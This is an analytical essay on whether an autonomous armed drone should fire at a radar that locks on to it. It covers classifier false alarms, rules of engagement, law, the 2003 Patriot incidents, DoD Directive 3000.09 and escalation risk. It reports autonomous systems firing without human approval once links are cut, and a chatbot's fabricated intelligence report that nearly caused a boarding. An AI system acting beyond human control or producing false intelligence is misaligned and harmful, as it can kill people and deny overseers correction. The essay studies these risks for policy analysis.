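Many classifiers can only choose from the types they learned in training, so they assign a new kind of signal to the most similar type they know. *Online Specific Emitter Identification via Collision-Alleviated Signal Hash* (2025) notes that models trained on one set of emitters often mistake new emitters for members of that set. A classifier could therefore label a newly installed navigation radar as a missile radar, and its output would not show that the signal was unfamiliar.

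An open-set classifier can also label a signal "unknown", but this makes it less accurate on known signals. In an example from *Revolution of Wireless Signal Recognition for 6G* (2025), a survey of research on radio signals in general, a conventional classifier correctly identified 94.5% of known signals but could not detect unknown ones. An open-set version detected 95.5% of the unknown signals, but its accuracy on known signals fell to 86%. It would get about 140 of every 1,000 known signals wrong, compared with 55 for the conventional classifier. Both accuracy figures are for signals stronger than the noise. For radars in particular, Cocks and colleagues cite a 2022 paper that reported 88% accuracy on unknown signals at −10 dB, again on private data.

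Engineers must then decide what the aircraft should do with an unknown signal. In *Conditional-Hierarchical Open-Set Deep Learning for Robust Radio Signals Intelligence* (2026), Al-Jarrah and Alsusa describe software that first checks whether a signal is unfamiliar. The software classifies only familiar signals, separating drones from ground transmitters, and radars from civilian communications. They developed it with recorded drone signals and simulated ground signals. In their view, an unfamiliar signal may come from a malicious source.

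That assumption is sensible if a person investigates next. But in a crisis, an armed aircraft would treat a signal as hostile because the library has no record of it. The opposite assumption is also unsafe, because a real attacker may use a mode that nobody has recorded. Accuracy tests can't determine which risk to accept, so A's commanders would have to decide before the flight.

### Why a good classifier can be unreliable in a crisis

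Even a very accurate classifier can raise mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare. Suppose an aircraft encounters 1,000 emitters, of which 2 are about to guide a weapon. Its classifier catches 99% of the dangerous emitters and wrongly flags 1% of the others. These numbers are invented, and they assume better accuracy than the results above. The classifier will almost certainly flag both dangerous emitters, but it will also flag about 10 of the 998 harmless ones, so only 2 of the 12 alarms, or 17%, are true.

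Now suppose war has begun and 200 of the 1,000 emitters are about to guide a weapon. The classifier is the same, but 96% of its alarms are now true.

| | Crisis | War |
|---|---|---|
| Emitters about to guide a weapon | 2 | 200 |
| Other emitters | 998 | 800 |
| True alarms (99% of the first row) | about 2 | 198 |
| False alarms (1% of the second row) | about 10 | 8 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 17% | 96% |

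The general formula is Bayes' rule. If *p* is the share of emitters about to guide a weapon, *s* the share of these that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of other emitters that it wrongly flags, then the share of alarms that are true is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With these numbers, an alarm is 99 times as likely from a dangerous emitter as from a harmless one, so it multiplies the odds of danger by 99. In the crisis, the odds start at 1 to 499 and rise to about 1 to 5. In the war, they start at 1 to 4 and rise to about 25 to 1. For an alarm to be as trustworthy in the crisis as in the war, the classifier would have to flag only about one harmless emitter in 12,000, instead of one in 100.

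A classifier can score well on a test set and still have this problem. Researchers usually include a similar number of examples from each class in the test set, but a peacetime patrol may encounter almost none from the dangerous class. If nobody in the strait plans to fire, every alarm is false, however good the classifier is.

The calculation assumes that false alarms are spread evenly, but real errors tend to cluster. If the software mistakes one popular model of fishing-boat radar for a missile radar, it will probably do so every time it detects that model. The false-alarm rate could then average 1% overall but be much higher off a coast where many boats carry that radar.

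Commanders could reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence during a crisis than during a war. But the aircraft's settings would have to match the situation, and jamming could keep new settings from reaching it. Jamming is also ambiguous, because a state may jam an aircraft to prepare for an attack or to drive it away without shooting at it.

### The right radar, the wrong intention

An aircraft can identify a radar correctly and still misjudge what its operator intends. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 emitters are fire-control radars tracking the aircraft, and that only 2 of their crews are about to shoot. A perfect classifier would flag those 20 and no others. If the aircraft treated each flag as a sign of an imminent attack, only 2 of the 20 alarms (10%) would be true, a smaller share than in the previous example.

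Some research moves quickly from identifying a radar to judging whether it is hostile. *Convolutional Neural Network Approach for Emitter Association using Channel Identification* (2024) proposes using deep learning to classify signals as friend or foe as well as by type. A network can learn to associate a type of radar with a rival state, but during a crisis this would label all the rival's ships as foes, even though almost none of them is about to fire.

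A network may not be able to learn the difference from past encounters, because A's engineers might have thousands of recordings in which a ship tracked an aircraft and nothing happened, but few or none in which a missile followed. In their CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre identify this shortage as a general weakness of machine learning in military settings, since the events that matter most are rare. A more basic difficulty is that the captain of the patrol ship may not have decided yet whether to fire. If the decision depends on whether the aircraft turns away, even a perfect recording of the signal contains no fixed intention for the software to detect.

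Evidence from outside the radar signal would help more. An infrared sensor may detect a missile's hot exhaust, which shows that somebody has fired. Suppose this sensor had the same error rates as the classifier but erred independently of it. If both raised an alarm in the crisis example, the odds would rise from about 1:5 to about 20:1, and the alarm would be right roughly 95% of the time. But the aircraft would have to wait for the launch, and would then have at most the 40 seconds of the missile's flight to respond. Other clues, such as a radio warning from the ship or notice of an exercise, may show that the tracking is routine, if the aircraft has been given a way to use them.

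### Losing the right target after launch

Even if an aircraft classifies a radar correctly, its missile may hit something else. On 28 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a NATO jet fired an early version of the AGM-88 HARM, a US anti-radiation missile, in self-defence at a Serbian air-defence radar. The radar stopped transmitting, and the missile lost the signal it was following. It flew on into Bulgaria, which NATO was not attacking, and hit a house in Gorna Banya, a district of the capital, Sofia, damaging the house but hurting nobody.

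The crew were aiming at a real air-defence radar, so better recognition would not have saved the house. Later versions of the missile add satellite navigation, and some carry a small radar to find a target that has stopped transmitting. These features make a stray missile less likely, but they make it harder for a ship's crew to save themselves by switching off their radar.

The same could happen in the strait. If the patrol ship's crew saw the launch and shut down their radar, an older missile might pick up a merchant ship's signal or hit nothing. Investigators could not assume that the ship it struck was the one the aircraft had classified as a threat. They would need to know what the aircraft selected and what the missile followed after launch.

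### Could a machine do better than a crew?

Human crews make both kinds of mistake. During the 1991 Gulf War, the tail gunner of a US B-52 bomber mistook an escorting US F-4G for an Iraqi fighter and targeted it with the bomber's gun radar. The F-4G's pilot correctly judged that someone was aiming at the aircraft, but mistook the signal for that of an Iraqi anti-aircraft gun and fired a HARM. The missile damaged the bomber's tail but hurt nobody. Better recognition might have prevented the launch, because a US aircraft's radar library could have included the radar of a US bomber.

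Software already does the early steps on crewed aircraft, and no person could replace it. Agnihotri and Kaur's program processed about 15,000 pulses a second. The choice between a person and a machine therefore matters only for the last judgement, whether to treat the signal as an attack. Horowitz and Scharre write that machines could have advantages here because they feel no fear, have no earlier decision to defend, and can repeat the same procedure exactly. An uncrewed aircraft also has no pilot to save, so its designers could program it to accept the risk of waiting until someone fires.

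The same paper also cautions that machine-learning systems can outperform people in a laboratory and then fail badly when conditions change. People may also have useful context. A frightened pilot may misread a signal, but may also know that the ship below has tracked every patrol for a month without firing. Engineers could give the software that history only if they anticipated that it would matter.

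None of the recognition experiments described above compared software with a crew, so they can't show which is better. A convincing test would give both the same recorded encounters, with the crews under realistic stress and time pressure. Most encounters should be harmless, as they are in a crisis, and some should involve real fire-control radars whose operators had no plan to shoot. The test should also include unfamiliar signals, as well as receivers and locations absent from the software's training data. It should count false alarms separately from missed attacks, because overall accuracy can be high even when the rate of either is dangerous.

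To show with 95% confidence that a system wrongly flags fewer than one harmless emitter in 12,000, testers would need about 36,000 independent harmless encounters without one false alarm. Simulation can supply that many, but only with assumptions about how crews behave when they are not about to attack, which would need checking against real encounters. A military could gather some of the evidence by running the software on ordinary patrols with the weapons disconnected and recording each time it would have fired.

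## Why would an aircraft be allowed to fire first?

A's aircraft could act on its classification of the radar only because people had decided before the flight that this classification allowed it to fire. Armed forces give this permission through rules of engagement, and US rules let forces fire first if they face an imminent threat. A's aircraft follows a simplified version of that rule, in which a signal that looks like missile guidance counts as an imminent threat.

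### Hostile act and hostile intent

The main public text is the Standing Rules of Engagement, which the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in 2005. Parts of it are secret, but its definitions of "hostile act" and "hostile intent" are public. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or people and property it has designated for protection. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against any of these. Both terms also cover force, or the threat of it, meant to stop US forces from carrying out their mission. A commander who faces either one has the right and the obligation to defend the unit.

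Once the US government has declared a force hostile, US troops may attack it whatever it is doing. B's navy would probably not have that status in a crisis short of war, so under rules like these A's aircraft could fire only in response to something the patrol ship did.

The instruction adds that "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate. It leaves the judgement to the people on the spot, who must consider all the facts and circumstances they know at the time. A ship's captain can consider last week's diplomacy and the tone of a radio call, but A's software would probably not have that information. When time allows, US forces should also warn the other side and give it a chance to stop, but A's aircraft may be unable to do so.

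US commanders have reason to want permission to fire first. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The crew had watched the jet approach and did not fire, and Navy investigators faulted the captain for failing to defend his ship. In July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes, also in the Gulf, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. A rule strict enough to have saved the airliner might have led to the deaths of another ship's crew. Any rule for A's aircraft involves the same trade-off, except that the aircraft has no crew on board to protect.

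### Imminent attack in international law

The UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Under a strict reading, A would have to wait until B had fired. Many governments, including those of the US and Britain, hold that a state may also act against an attack that is about to happen.

They often trace this view to the *Caroline*, a steamer that British forces destroyed in US territory in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, replied that self-defence requires a necessity that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The launch in the strait might meet the condition about time, since the aircraft had only seconds, but it would probably fail the condition about means if the aircraft could have turned away.

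Modern versions of the test are looser. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed weighing how immediate and probable an attack is, how much harm it would do, and whether the defender will have another chance to stop it. A's lawyers could argue that the aircraft would have had no later chance to stop an attack. B's lawyers could reply that radar tracking did not make an attack probable, and that A stood to lose one machine.

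Lawyers also disagree about how serious an attack must be before it triggers the right of self-defence. The International Court of Justice distinguishes the gravest uses of force from lesser ones, whereas the US government has long held that any unlawful use of force can trigger it. In 2003 the court did not rule out that mining a single military vessel could be enough. That ship had a crew, so the case does not settle whether an attack on one uncrewed aircraft would count.

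### Does lock-on alone show hostile intent?

Pilots who treat lock-on as hostile intent want to act before a missile is launched. During the 1990s, US aircraft patrolling the no-fly zones over Iraq fired at radars that had tracked them. Iraqi forces had also shot at such patrols, so the crews had a reason besides the radar signal to expect a missile.

Other crews have held their fire. Japan's government said that a Chinese frigate aimed a fire-control radar at a Japanese destroyer in January 2013, and that a South Korean destroyer did the same to a Japanese patrol aircraft in December 2018. China and South Korea denied the accusations. No one fired in either encounter, so if Japan's account is right, a lock-on does not always lead to an attack. The Japanese crews may have judged that their country's relations with China and South Korea made an attack unlikely.

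The published US definitions don't settle the dispute, because they don't list lock-on, or any other single signal, as proof of hostile intent. An instruction to consider all the circumstances suggests that lock-on should count for more after a week of shooting than on a routine patrol. If A's programmers wrote "lock-on permits launch" into the software, they removed that distinction and gave the aircraft broader permission than a human crew has under the US rules, even though the wording might look similar.

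### Self-defence when nobody is on board

The case for self-defence is weaker when no crew is at risk, but US policy does not rule out self-defence for uncrewed aircraft. The 2005 definitions cover US forces and designated property, with no stated exception for uncrewed equipment. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also provides for autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. It exempts these weapons from a special review by senior officials if an operator supervises them and they attack only "materiel" (equipment).

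This exemption concerns how the Pentagon approves a weapon for development and use. It does not authorise a shot in any particular encounter. It also fits the scenario poorly, because the operator had lost contact and the aircraft attacked equipment that had sailors beside it.

Self-defence must be necessary and proportionate. If A can afford to replace the aircraft, killing sailors to save it is hard to justify on either ground. A's commanders might answer that the aircraft was protecting a crewed ship behind it, or that B would shoot down every patrol if it could do so without risk. The first argument could justify a shot because it is about saving lives. The second is about deterrence, which A could pursue by other means, such as sanctions or a response that its leaders choose after they know what happened.

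### How much time is there to decide?

The patrol ship's missile would take 40 seconds to reach A's aircraft. Whether a person can review the shot in that time depends mostly on how much they check. The figures below are assumptions for illustration.

| Step (assumed times, in seconds) | Quick approval | Approval after checking |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and classify the lock-on | 2 | 5 |
| Send the data to an officer ashore | 1 | 2 |
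| Officer reads and understands it | 8 | 15 |
| Officer checks other sources or asks a superior | 0 | 45 |
| Send the order back | 1 | 2 |
| Prepare and release the weapon | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 15 | 74 |

While the link works, most of the time needed to get approval to fire is spent on the officer's decision, not on transmission. A signal relayed by a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, takes roughly a quarter of a second to travel from the aircraft to the ground, plus time for encryption and processing. The officer can approve within 40 seconds, but that leaves time to do little more than agree with the software.

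The real limit is tighter, because the aircraft's own missile also needs time to arrive. Suppose the ship's crew launch *L* seconds after lock-on, and the decision to attack the radar takes *D* seconds. If both missiles fly at 1,000 metres a second, the ship's missile reaches the aircraft after *L* + 40 seconds and the aircraft's missile reaches the ship after *D* + 40. The aircraft destroys the radar in time only if

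*D* < *L*.

The distance cancels out, so the time available for the decision is the interval between lock-on and the ship's launch, which the aircraft cannot determine in advance. If the crew would launch after 10 seconds, the quick approval in the table would come too late, but software acting alone, which needs 5 seconds on the same assumptions, would be in time.

Firing first is attractive because an aircraft that waits for proof of a launch can no longer save itself by destroying the radar, unless its missile is much faster than the ship's. Firing back may still help if the crew see the aircraft's missile coming and switch off the radar, because a ship's missile that depends on that radar would lose its guidance. But some missiles carry their own radar for the last part of the flight, and switching off the ship's radar would come too late to stop those. The aircraft could better use the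 40 seconds to turn away, release decoys or jam the missile's guidance, none of which endangers anyone on the ship.

If jamming cuts the link, an officer's review could take hours or never happen. A's commanders must therefore decide before take-off whether the aircraft will hold its fire until the link returns or fire on its own. In the earlier crisis example, only 17% of alarms were true, so an aircraft that fired at every alarm would attack about five harmless emitters for each dangerous one. Holding fire would avoid those mistaken attacks, but a dangerous emitter might destroy the aircraft.

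### Three Patriot incidents in 2003

During the first two weeks of the Iraq War, US Patriot air-defence units were involved in three cases of mistaken identity. In each case, people and machines had to classify a target within seconds or minutes. In one, an aircraft fired at a radar that was tracking it.

The most detailed published findings concern a Royal Air Force Tornado jet shot down on 22 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their screen for an anti-radiation missile flying straight at them. The jet did not answer their IFF query. The crew fired, and both airmen died.

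The Patriot computer had classified the jet by its flight path and other features, including its lack of an IFF response. The criteria were meant to cover the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and a descending jet could meet them. The RAF's board of inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the threat known to exist in Iraq.

The IFF check failed on both sides. The Tornado's system had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit did not show it. The Patriot battery could send encrypted queries, but its crew had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all Coalition aircraft used.

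The crew had about one minute to decide. The board found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But their training had taught them to engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. Much of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The board called this "autonomous" operation because the unit was working alone, not because a machine chose the target. A's aircraft would be similarly isolated once jamming cut its link.

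The crew had followed their rules of engagement, which allowed them to fire in self-defence. The board listed those rules among the causes because they did not stop a crew from treating a friendly aircraft as an attacking missile. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause.

US Central Command put more emphasis on the Tornado's faulty IFF. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the command's investigators found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. They found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline. Repairing the IFF would have protected this jet, but under the same criteria and rules, a crew could still have fired at the next aircraft that failed to reply.

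Two days later, on 24 March, a US Patriot radar south of Najaf tracked a US Air Force F-16 on its way to a mission near Baghdad. The pilot mistook the radar for an Iraqi air-defence system and fired a HARM at it. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody. According to press accounts, the Patriot's crew were sheltering from artillery fire and had left the system in automatic mode. If so, the pilot was reacting to tracking that nobody on the ground had decided to start.

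Central Command announced the incident, but the US military has published nothing on it as detailed as the British inquiry. The public record doesn't show what the F-16's warning receiver displayed or how long the pilot had to decide. Iraqi forces had been declared hostile by then, so US rules would have let the pilot attack an Iraqi radar even if it wasn't tracking the aircraft. The mistake was thinking the radar was Iraqi. Identifying it correctly would not have made the pilot safe, however, because a Patriot crew had killed two allied airmen two days before.

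Najaf is the closest human precedent for the strait. An F-16 detected a radar tracking it, and its pilot wrongly inferred an attack and fired an anti-radiation missile first. Unlike in the strait, the aircraft had a pilot to protect, the two opposing countries were already at war, and the victims belonged to the pilot's own armed forces, which could ask the pilot what had happened and had no reason to retaliate. The incident is therefore evidence that such a strike can happen, but not of how a rival state would respond.

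On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Central Command's investigators concluded that Patriot operators had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi ballistic missile, a kind of target they were there to shoot down.

Accounts differ on whether people made the final decision to fire. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green wrote in 2019 that they did. Scharre's book *Army of None* gives a less clear account, in which officers ordered the launchers to be ready and the system, which was set to fire automatically, launched at once. In that version, the officers meant the order as preparation, but it had the effect of permission to fire. The same could happen if a commander "arms" an aircraft for a patrol without realising that an alarm will then trigger a launch with no further check.

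The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's record in 2005. It criticised unreliable IFF, poor sharing of information between units, and largely automatic operation that trained crews to trust the software. It also noted that Coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 sorties in an area with about 60 Patriot units, so even a very rare error was likely to occur. A fleet of armed aircraft on daily patrols would face the same problem.

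### A false report that officials caught in time

A more recent error ended without a shot being fired because officials had time to check the evidence. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a document that circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. The document claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning to intercept the ship.

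The claim came from a chatbot. The Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that an analyst had asked it about intelligence on the ship's cargo list from US Special Operations Command Pacific, a headquarters in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and drew a false conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, so readers up the chain of command saw a familiar format and had no obvious reason to doubt the report.

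By the time officials looked more closely, military aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were getting ready. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that they discovered AI had produced the claim and stopped the operation before anyone approached the ship. Planning the boarding gave them time to reread the report. The aircraft in the strait would have no comparable delay between reaching a conclusion and firing a missile.

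The episode is weaker evidence that review works than it first appears. Officials stopped the operation, but several earlier readers had accepted the report, and it is unclear whether any procedure required the check that caught the error. The sources also warned that similar errors had happened before and that the military has no common standard for catching them.

The account comes entirely from four unnamed sources who spoke to CNN. Other outlets repeated it without independently confirming it, and the Pentagon had made no official statement at the time. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used, according to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*. One source said the report "almost started a war", which is an opinion about how China would have responded to a boarding that never took place.

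### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. It requires designers to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to one. Its definition of failure includes human error, jamming, imitated signals and unanticipated situations as well as broken equipment, so most of the possible causes in the strait would count as failures.

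Whether the strike was an unintended engagement depends on what A's commanders intended. The patrol ship was not an intended target if they meant the aircraft to attack only radars guiding a missile, but it fell within their instructions if they approved attacks on any fire-control radar that locked on, even if they regretted the result. The directive does not resolve this ambiguity because it leaves the definitions of "hostile act" and "hostile intent" to the rules of engagement.

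Several of its requirements are relevant to an aircraft like A's. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, including an adversary's countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match its commanders' intentions, and if it can't, it must stop or request further input from an operator. An aircraft whose link had been cut could not request input, so it would have to stop. But this rule applies only once the aircraft is outside its limits. If its commanders had authorised attacks on tracking radars anywhere in the strait for the length of the patrol, the rule would not have prevented such an attack.

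Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review if the military need is urgent. The directive does not set a maximum rate of false alarms. It states that reducing failures means reaching an acceptable level of risk while still achieving the mission, not "never engaging targets".

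The 2023 text omits the 2012 rule that stopped some weapons from choosing new targets after losing contact. It does not specifically prohibit an approved autonomous aircraft from firing while its link is down.

That version is the latest one the Pentagon has published. In a March briefing, the Congressional Research Service (2026) gave January 2023 as the date of the most recent update. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new version within 90 days, by 3 September. Just Security still described the update as pending in July, and no new text appears to have been published since. The Pentagon may have finished one without releasing it.

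The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for "controllable" systems, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. A's officers could do neither after the jamming began. The new directive would rule out firing without a link if it applied that definition to every moment of a flight, but it would change little for the aircraft in the strait if it applied the definition only to a system's normal operation.

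### Ways to prevent the shot, and what they cost

The simplest safeguard is to require a person's approval for every shot outside a declared war, and to make the aircraft hold its fire if no approval arrives. This rule would have saved the sailors in the strait. The US Air Force has already promised human approval for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, and rival states could make the same promise to each other.

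It might also have led to the loss of A's aircraft. B could jam the link and then shoot the aircraft down, knowing it would not shoot back. Many officers would object that a weapon an enemy can disarm with a radio transmitter is of little use. US military planners have a related worry about speed. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026 without public announcement, says future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official, asked about the change, said a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

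The objection is strongest in a war, when an aircraft that can't fire without a link may be useless and most radars that track it may be guiding missiles. On a peacetime patrol, A would be risking equipment to avoid killing people by mistake. The Tornado case suggests a different weakness in the rule, because a person approved that mistake within a minute. Approval would protect the ship better if the officer also had to see evidence, such as the heat of a missile launch, from a second kind of sensor. By then, though, an attack on the radar would probably be too late to save the aircraft.

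A's commanders could also set geographic limits, which do not depend on an officer's judgement in the moment. If the aircraft stayed beyond the range of B's missiles, a lock-on would pose no immediate danger. But B could then push the aircraft out of any area by sending a ship there. If B's ships carried missiles with a range of 50 km, one ship in the middle of a strait 100 km wide would close the full width to A's patrols.

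A less restrictive limit would let the aircraft fly anywhere but disable its weapons near B's ships or in disputed waters. A could still watch the strait but would have to accept that it might lose the aircraft. This limit depends on accurate navigation, and an adversary that jams the data link may also jam satellite navigation. The software would therefore have to keep the weapons disabled whenever the aircraft's position was uncertain.

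The aircraft could also respond to lock-on by leaving. Suppose it is already flying directly away from the ship at 250 metres a second when the crew launch a missile that flies at 1,000 metres a second and has a range of 50 km. The missile gains 750 metres on the aircraft every second, so it can close a gap of at most 37.5 km in its 50 seconds of flight. The aircraft escapes only if it is farther away than that at launch. The distance needed would be greater if the aircraft first had to turn, and smaller if the missile slowed down late in its flight.

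Withdrawing puts the mission at risk even when it saves the aircraft. Once B's crews learned that a lock-on made the patrol turn back, they could do it every day with little effort. A would then have to put lives at risk by sending a crewed ship or aircraft, or stop watching that part of the strait. Jamming the radar or releasing decoys might let the aircraft stay longer. The directive makes such weapons easier to approve, since autonomous systems that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment do not need the senior review.

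An adversary can exploit a ban on firing, but it can also exploit permission to fire by imitating a fire-control radar near a harmless ship to trick the aircraft into attacking the ship. US senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon in June how it was balancing rapid adoption of autonomous weapons against manipulation "designed specifically to cause friendly fire or civilian harm". Losing patrols to harassment is less dangerous than being tricked into an attack, and A's leaders could take time to decide how to respond to the harassment.

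None of these limits would suit both peace and war, and an aircraft without a link could not receive new ones. If war began, it would keep holding its fire or turning away, and B might destroy it. A's commanders could avoid that loss by letting the aircraft decide whether war had started, but it would have to infer this from the same ambiguous signals that led it to attack the patrol ship.

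## Would one mistaken strike start a war?

It could. Theories of escalation explain how B's leaders might mistake the strike for the start of a larger attack, but past incidents and wargames suggest that limited retaliation is more likely. However, the best-known wargames were about a state losing an uncrewed aircraft, whereas in the strait an uncrewed aircraft has killed people.

### Fear of being struck first

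In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described how two sides can end up fighting although neither wants to. In his example, a householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other is thinking the same.

B's leaders would face a similar problem after the strike. Suppose they can either wait or launch a general attack on A's forces. Let *p* be the probability that A is about to attack, *L* the loss B would suffer in a war that A started, and *F* the loss in a war that B started. Attacking costs B *F* for certain, and waiting costs *pL* on average, so attacking is the better choice only if

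*p* > *F*/*L*.

If *L* is 100 and *F* is 80, B's leaders would have to be more than 80% sure that an attack was coming. If the loss of the radar left B's forces more exposed, *L* might rise to 130, and the threshold would fall to about 62%. The strike would therefore push B towards war both by making an attack seem more likely and by making it more dangerous to wait. A's leaders could do the same calculation. Even if they knew their missile had been fired by mistake, they might fear that B would not believe this, and they might prepare for an attack in a way that alarmed B further.

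The pressure to strike first may be especially strong at sea, where a few missiles can disable a ship. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* notes that naval history shows the advantage of doing so and that Chinese doctrine emphasises it.

Deaths could also lead B to retaliate, even if its leaders were sure that no further attack was coming. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) draws on psychological research which found that anger makes people more willing to take risks to avenge a past harm. Leaders may also worry that the public will think them weak, or that doing nothing will encourage the rival to attack again.

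### Why a lost radar may look like the start of an air attack

An air force planning a large attack usually tries to destroy the defender's radars first. On the opening night of the 1991 Gulf War, US helicopters destroyed two Iraqi early-warning radars to clear a path for the aircraft behind them. B's commanders would know this history, so they might think the strike on the ship was the first of many.

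Barry Posen, a US political scientist, examined a nuclear version of the problem in *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991). In a conventional war in Europe, NATO would have attacked Soviet air defences to protect its aircraft. Those attacks would also have made it harder for the Soviet Union to detect or stop a nuclear attack, so Soviet leaders might have feared for their nuclear forces even if NATO had no plans to attack those forces.

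Posen traced this danger to offensive military plans, the confusion of war, and the "security dilemma", in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) argues that artificial intelligence could aggravate all three, partly by leaving less time to correct a misreading. Johnson also points out that a threatened state's response may look like unprovoked aggression to the state that provoked it. If A's leaders believed their aircraft had acted in self-defence, they might see B's next move as unprovoked.

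A strike on the patrol ship's radar would be a weak sign of a coming air campaign, because the radar protects only one ship and losing it would not open B's coast to bombers. A planned campaign would also normally hit many radars and command posts within minutes. If half an hour passed with no further attack, B's leaders would have good evidence that no campaign had begun, but they would have to wait to get it.

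### When automated weapons respond to each other

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes a severe crisis in which two rivals' swarms of autonomous weapons operate close together. The software would have to respond to signs of attack within a fraction of a second, by evading or firing back. A glint of sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame, a sudden manoeuvre or a malfunction could start an exchange of fire. Neither side could test beforehand how the two swarms would interact, because each would have only its own software.

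They compare this with a case from 2011, when two Amazon sellers' pricing programs raised the price of a biology textbook to $23.7 million. As their owners had instructed, one program set its price at about 1.27 times the rival's, and the other set its price just below the rival's, so each round of changes raised both prices by about 27%.

An exchange of fire could grow in a similar way. Suppose each engagement sets off *r* further engagements on average. If *r* is 0.5, one mistaken shot leads to about two engagements in total, and the fighting dies out. If *r* is 1.2 and each round takes 40 seconds, 15 rounds could follow in the ten minutes that leaders might need to convene, bringing the total to about 87 engagements. Real forces would run short of weapons or targets, so the growth would eventually stop.

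The value of *r* depends on how many weapons can fire without approval and what they treat as an attack. In the strait, A has one aircraft that can do this and B's weapons have human crews, so people would mainly decide what happens after the first shot. The danger would be greater if both states had autonomous weapons in the area.

In *Army of None*, Scharre compares the risk of a "flash war" to the "flash crash" of 2010. The Dow Jones share index lost nearly 9% within minutes as trading programs reacted to each other, then recovered in less than an hour, according to *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, a 2026 article. The fear is that a war could develop equally fast. Stock exchanges suspend trading when prices fall too far, but Altmann and Sauer point out that no authority can suspend a battle between states. They also recall that US and Soviet officers repeatedly received false warnings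 of nuclear attack during the Cold War and had time to check them, since even fast missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive.

Horowitz gives reasons to doubt that states would let matters go that far. Leaders dislike giving up control over escalation, and militaries want weapons that work, so they have reason to test software and limit what it may do. Automation might even help in a crisis by detecting a real launch sooner and giving leaders more time to think. But he also warns that speed pushes people towards intuitive judgements.

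### How rarely fear of attack has caused a war

In a 1995 article in *International Security*, Dan Reiter, another US political scientist, examined how often wars start because one side fears a surprise attack. He counted a war as pre-emptive only if the attacker struck mainly because it expected to be attacked soon. Only three of the 67 wars between states since 1816 met this definition: the First World War, China's intervention in the Korean War in 1950, and the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. Even in these cases, the attackers had other motives.

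Reiter argued that preemptive wars are rare partly because appearing to be the aggressor is politically damaging. In October 1973, Israel's leaders learned several hours in advance that Egypt and Syria would attack. They decided not to strike first, largely because they feared losing US support.

The inequality above suggests another reason. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a page from an online course, explains that pre-emptive war makes sense only when the advantage of striking first exceeds the harm of fighting at all. Since wars do great harm even to the side that starts them, *F* is usually close to *L*, and leaders must be nearly certain that an attack is coming before they strike first.

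Dan Lindley's *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* gives a much higher figure. Its best estimate is that 29% of 79 major wars since the Napoleonic Wars, or about 23, were pre-emptive or preventive. The share has risen since 1945. But states start preventive wars to stop a rival from becoming stronger over months or years. A mistaken attack on one radar would give B little reason to start one, so Reiter's narrower count is more relevant.

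His count still can't give the probability of war in the strait, because it leaves out the far more numerous crises in which leaders feared an attack but no war followed. It also doesn't rule out that B could retaliate out of anger or to deter another strike, and that the two states could then escalate to a war that neither had begun out of fear.

### What governments did after earlier mistakes

Governments have often had to decide how to respond to an accident or mistake by another state's armed forces.

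| Incident | Deaths | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Iraqi jet hits the USS Stark, 1987 | 37 | The United States did not attack Iraq |
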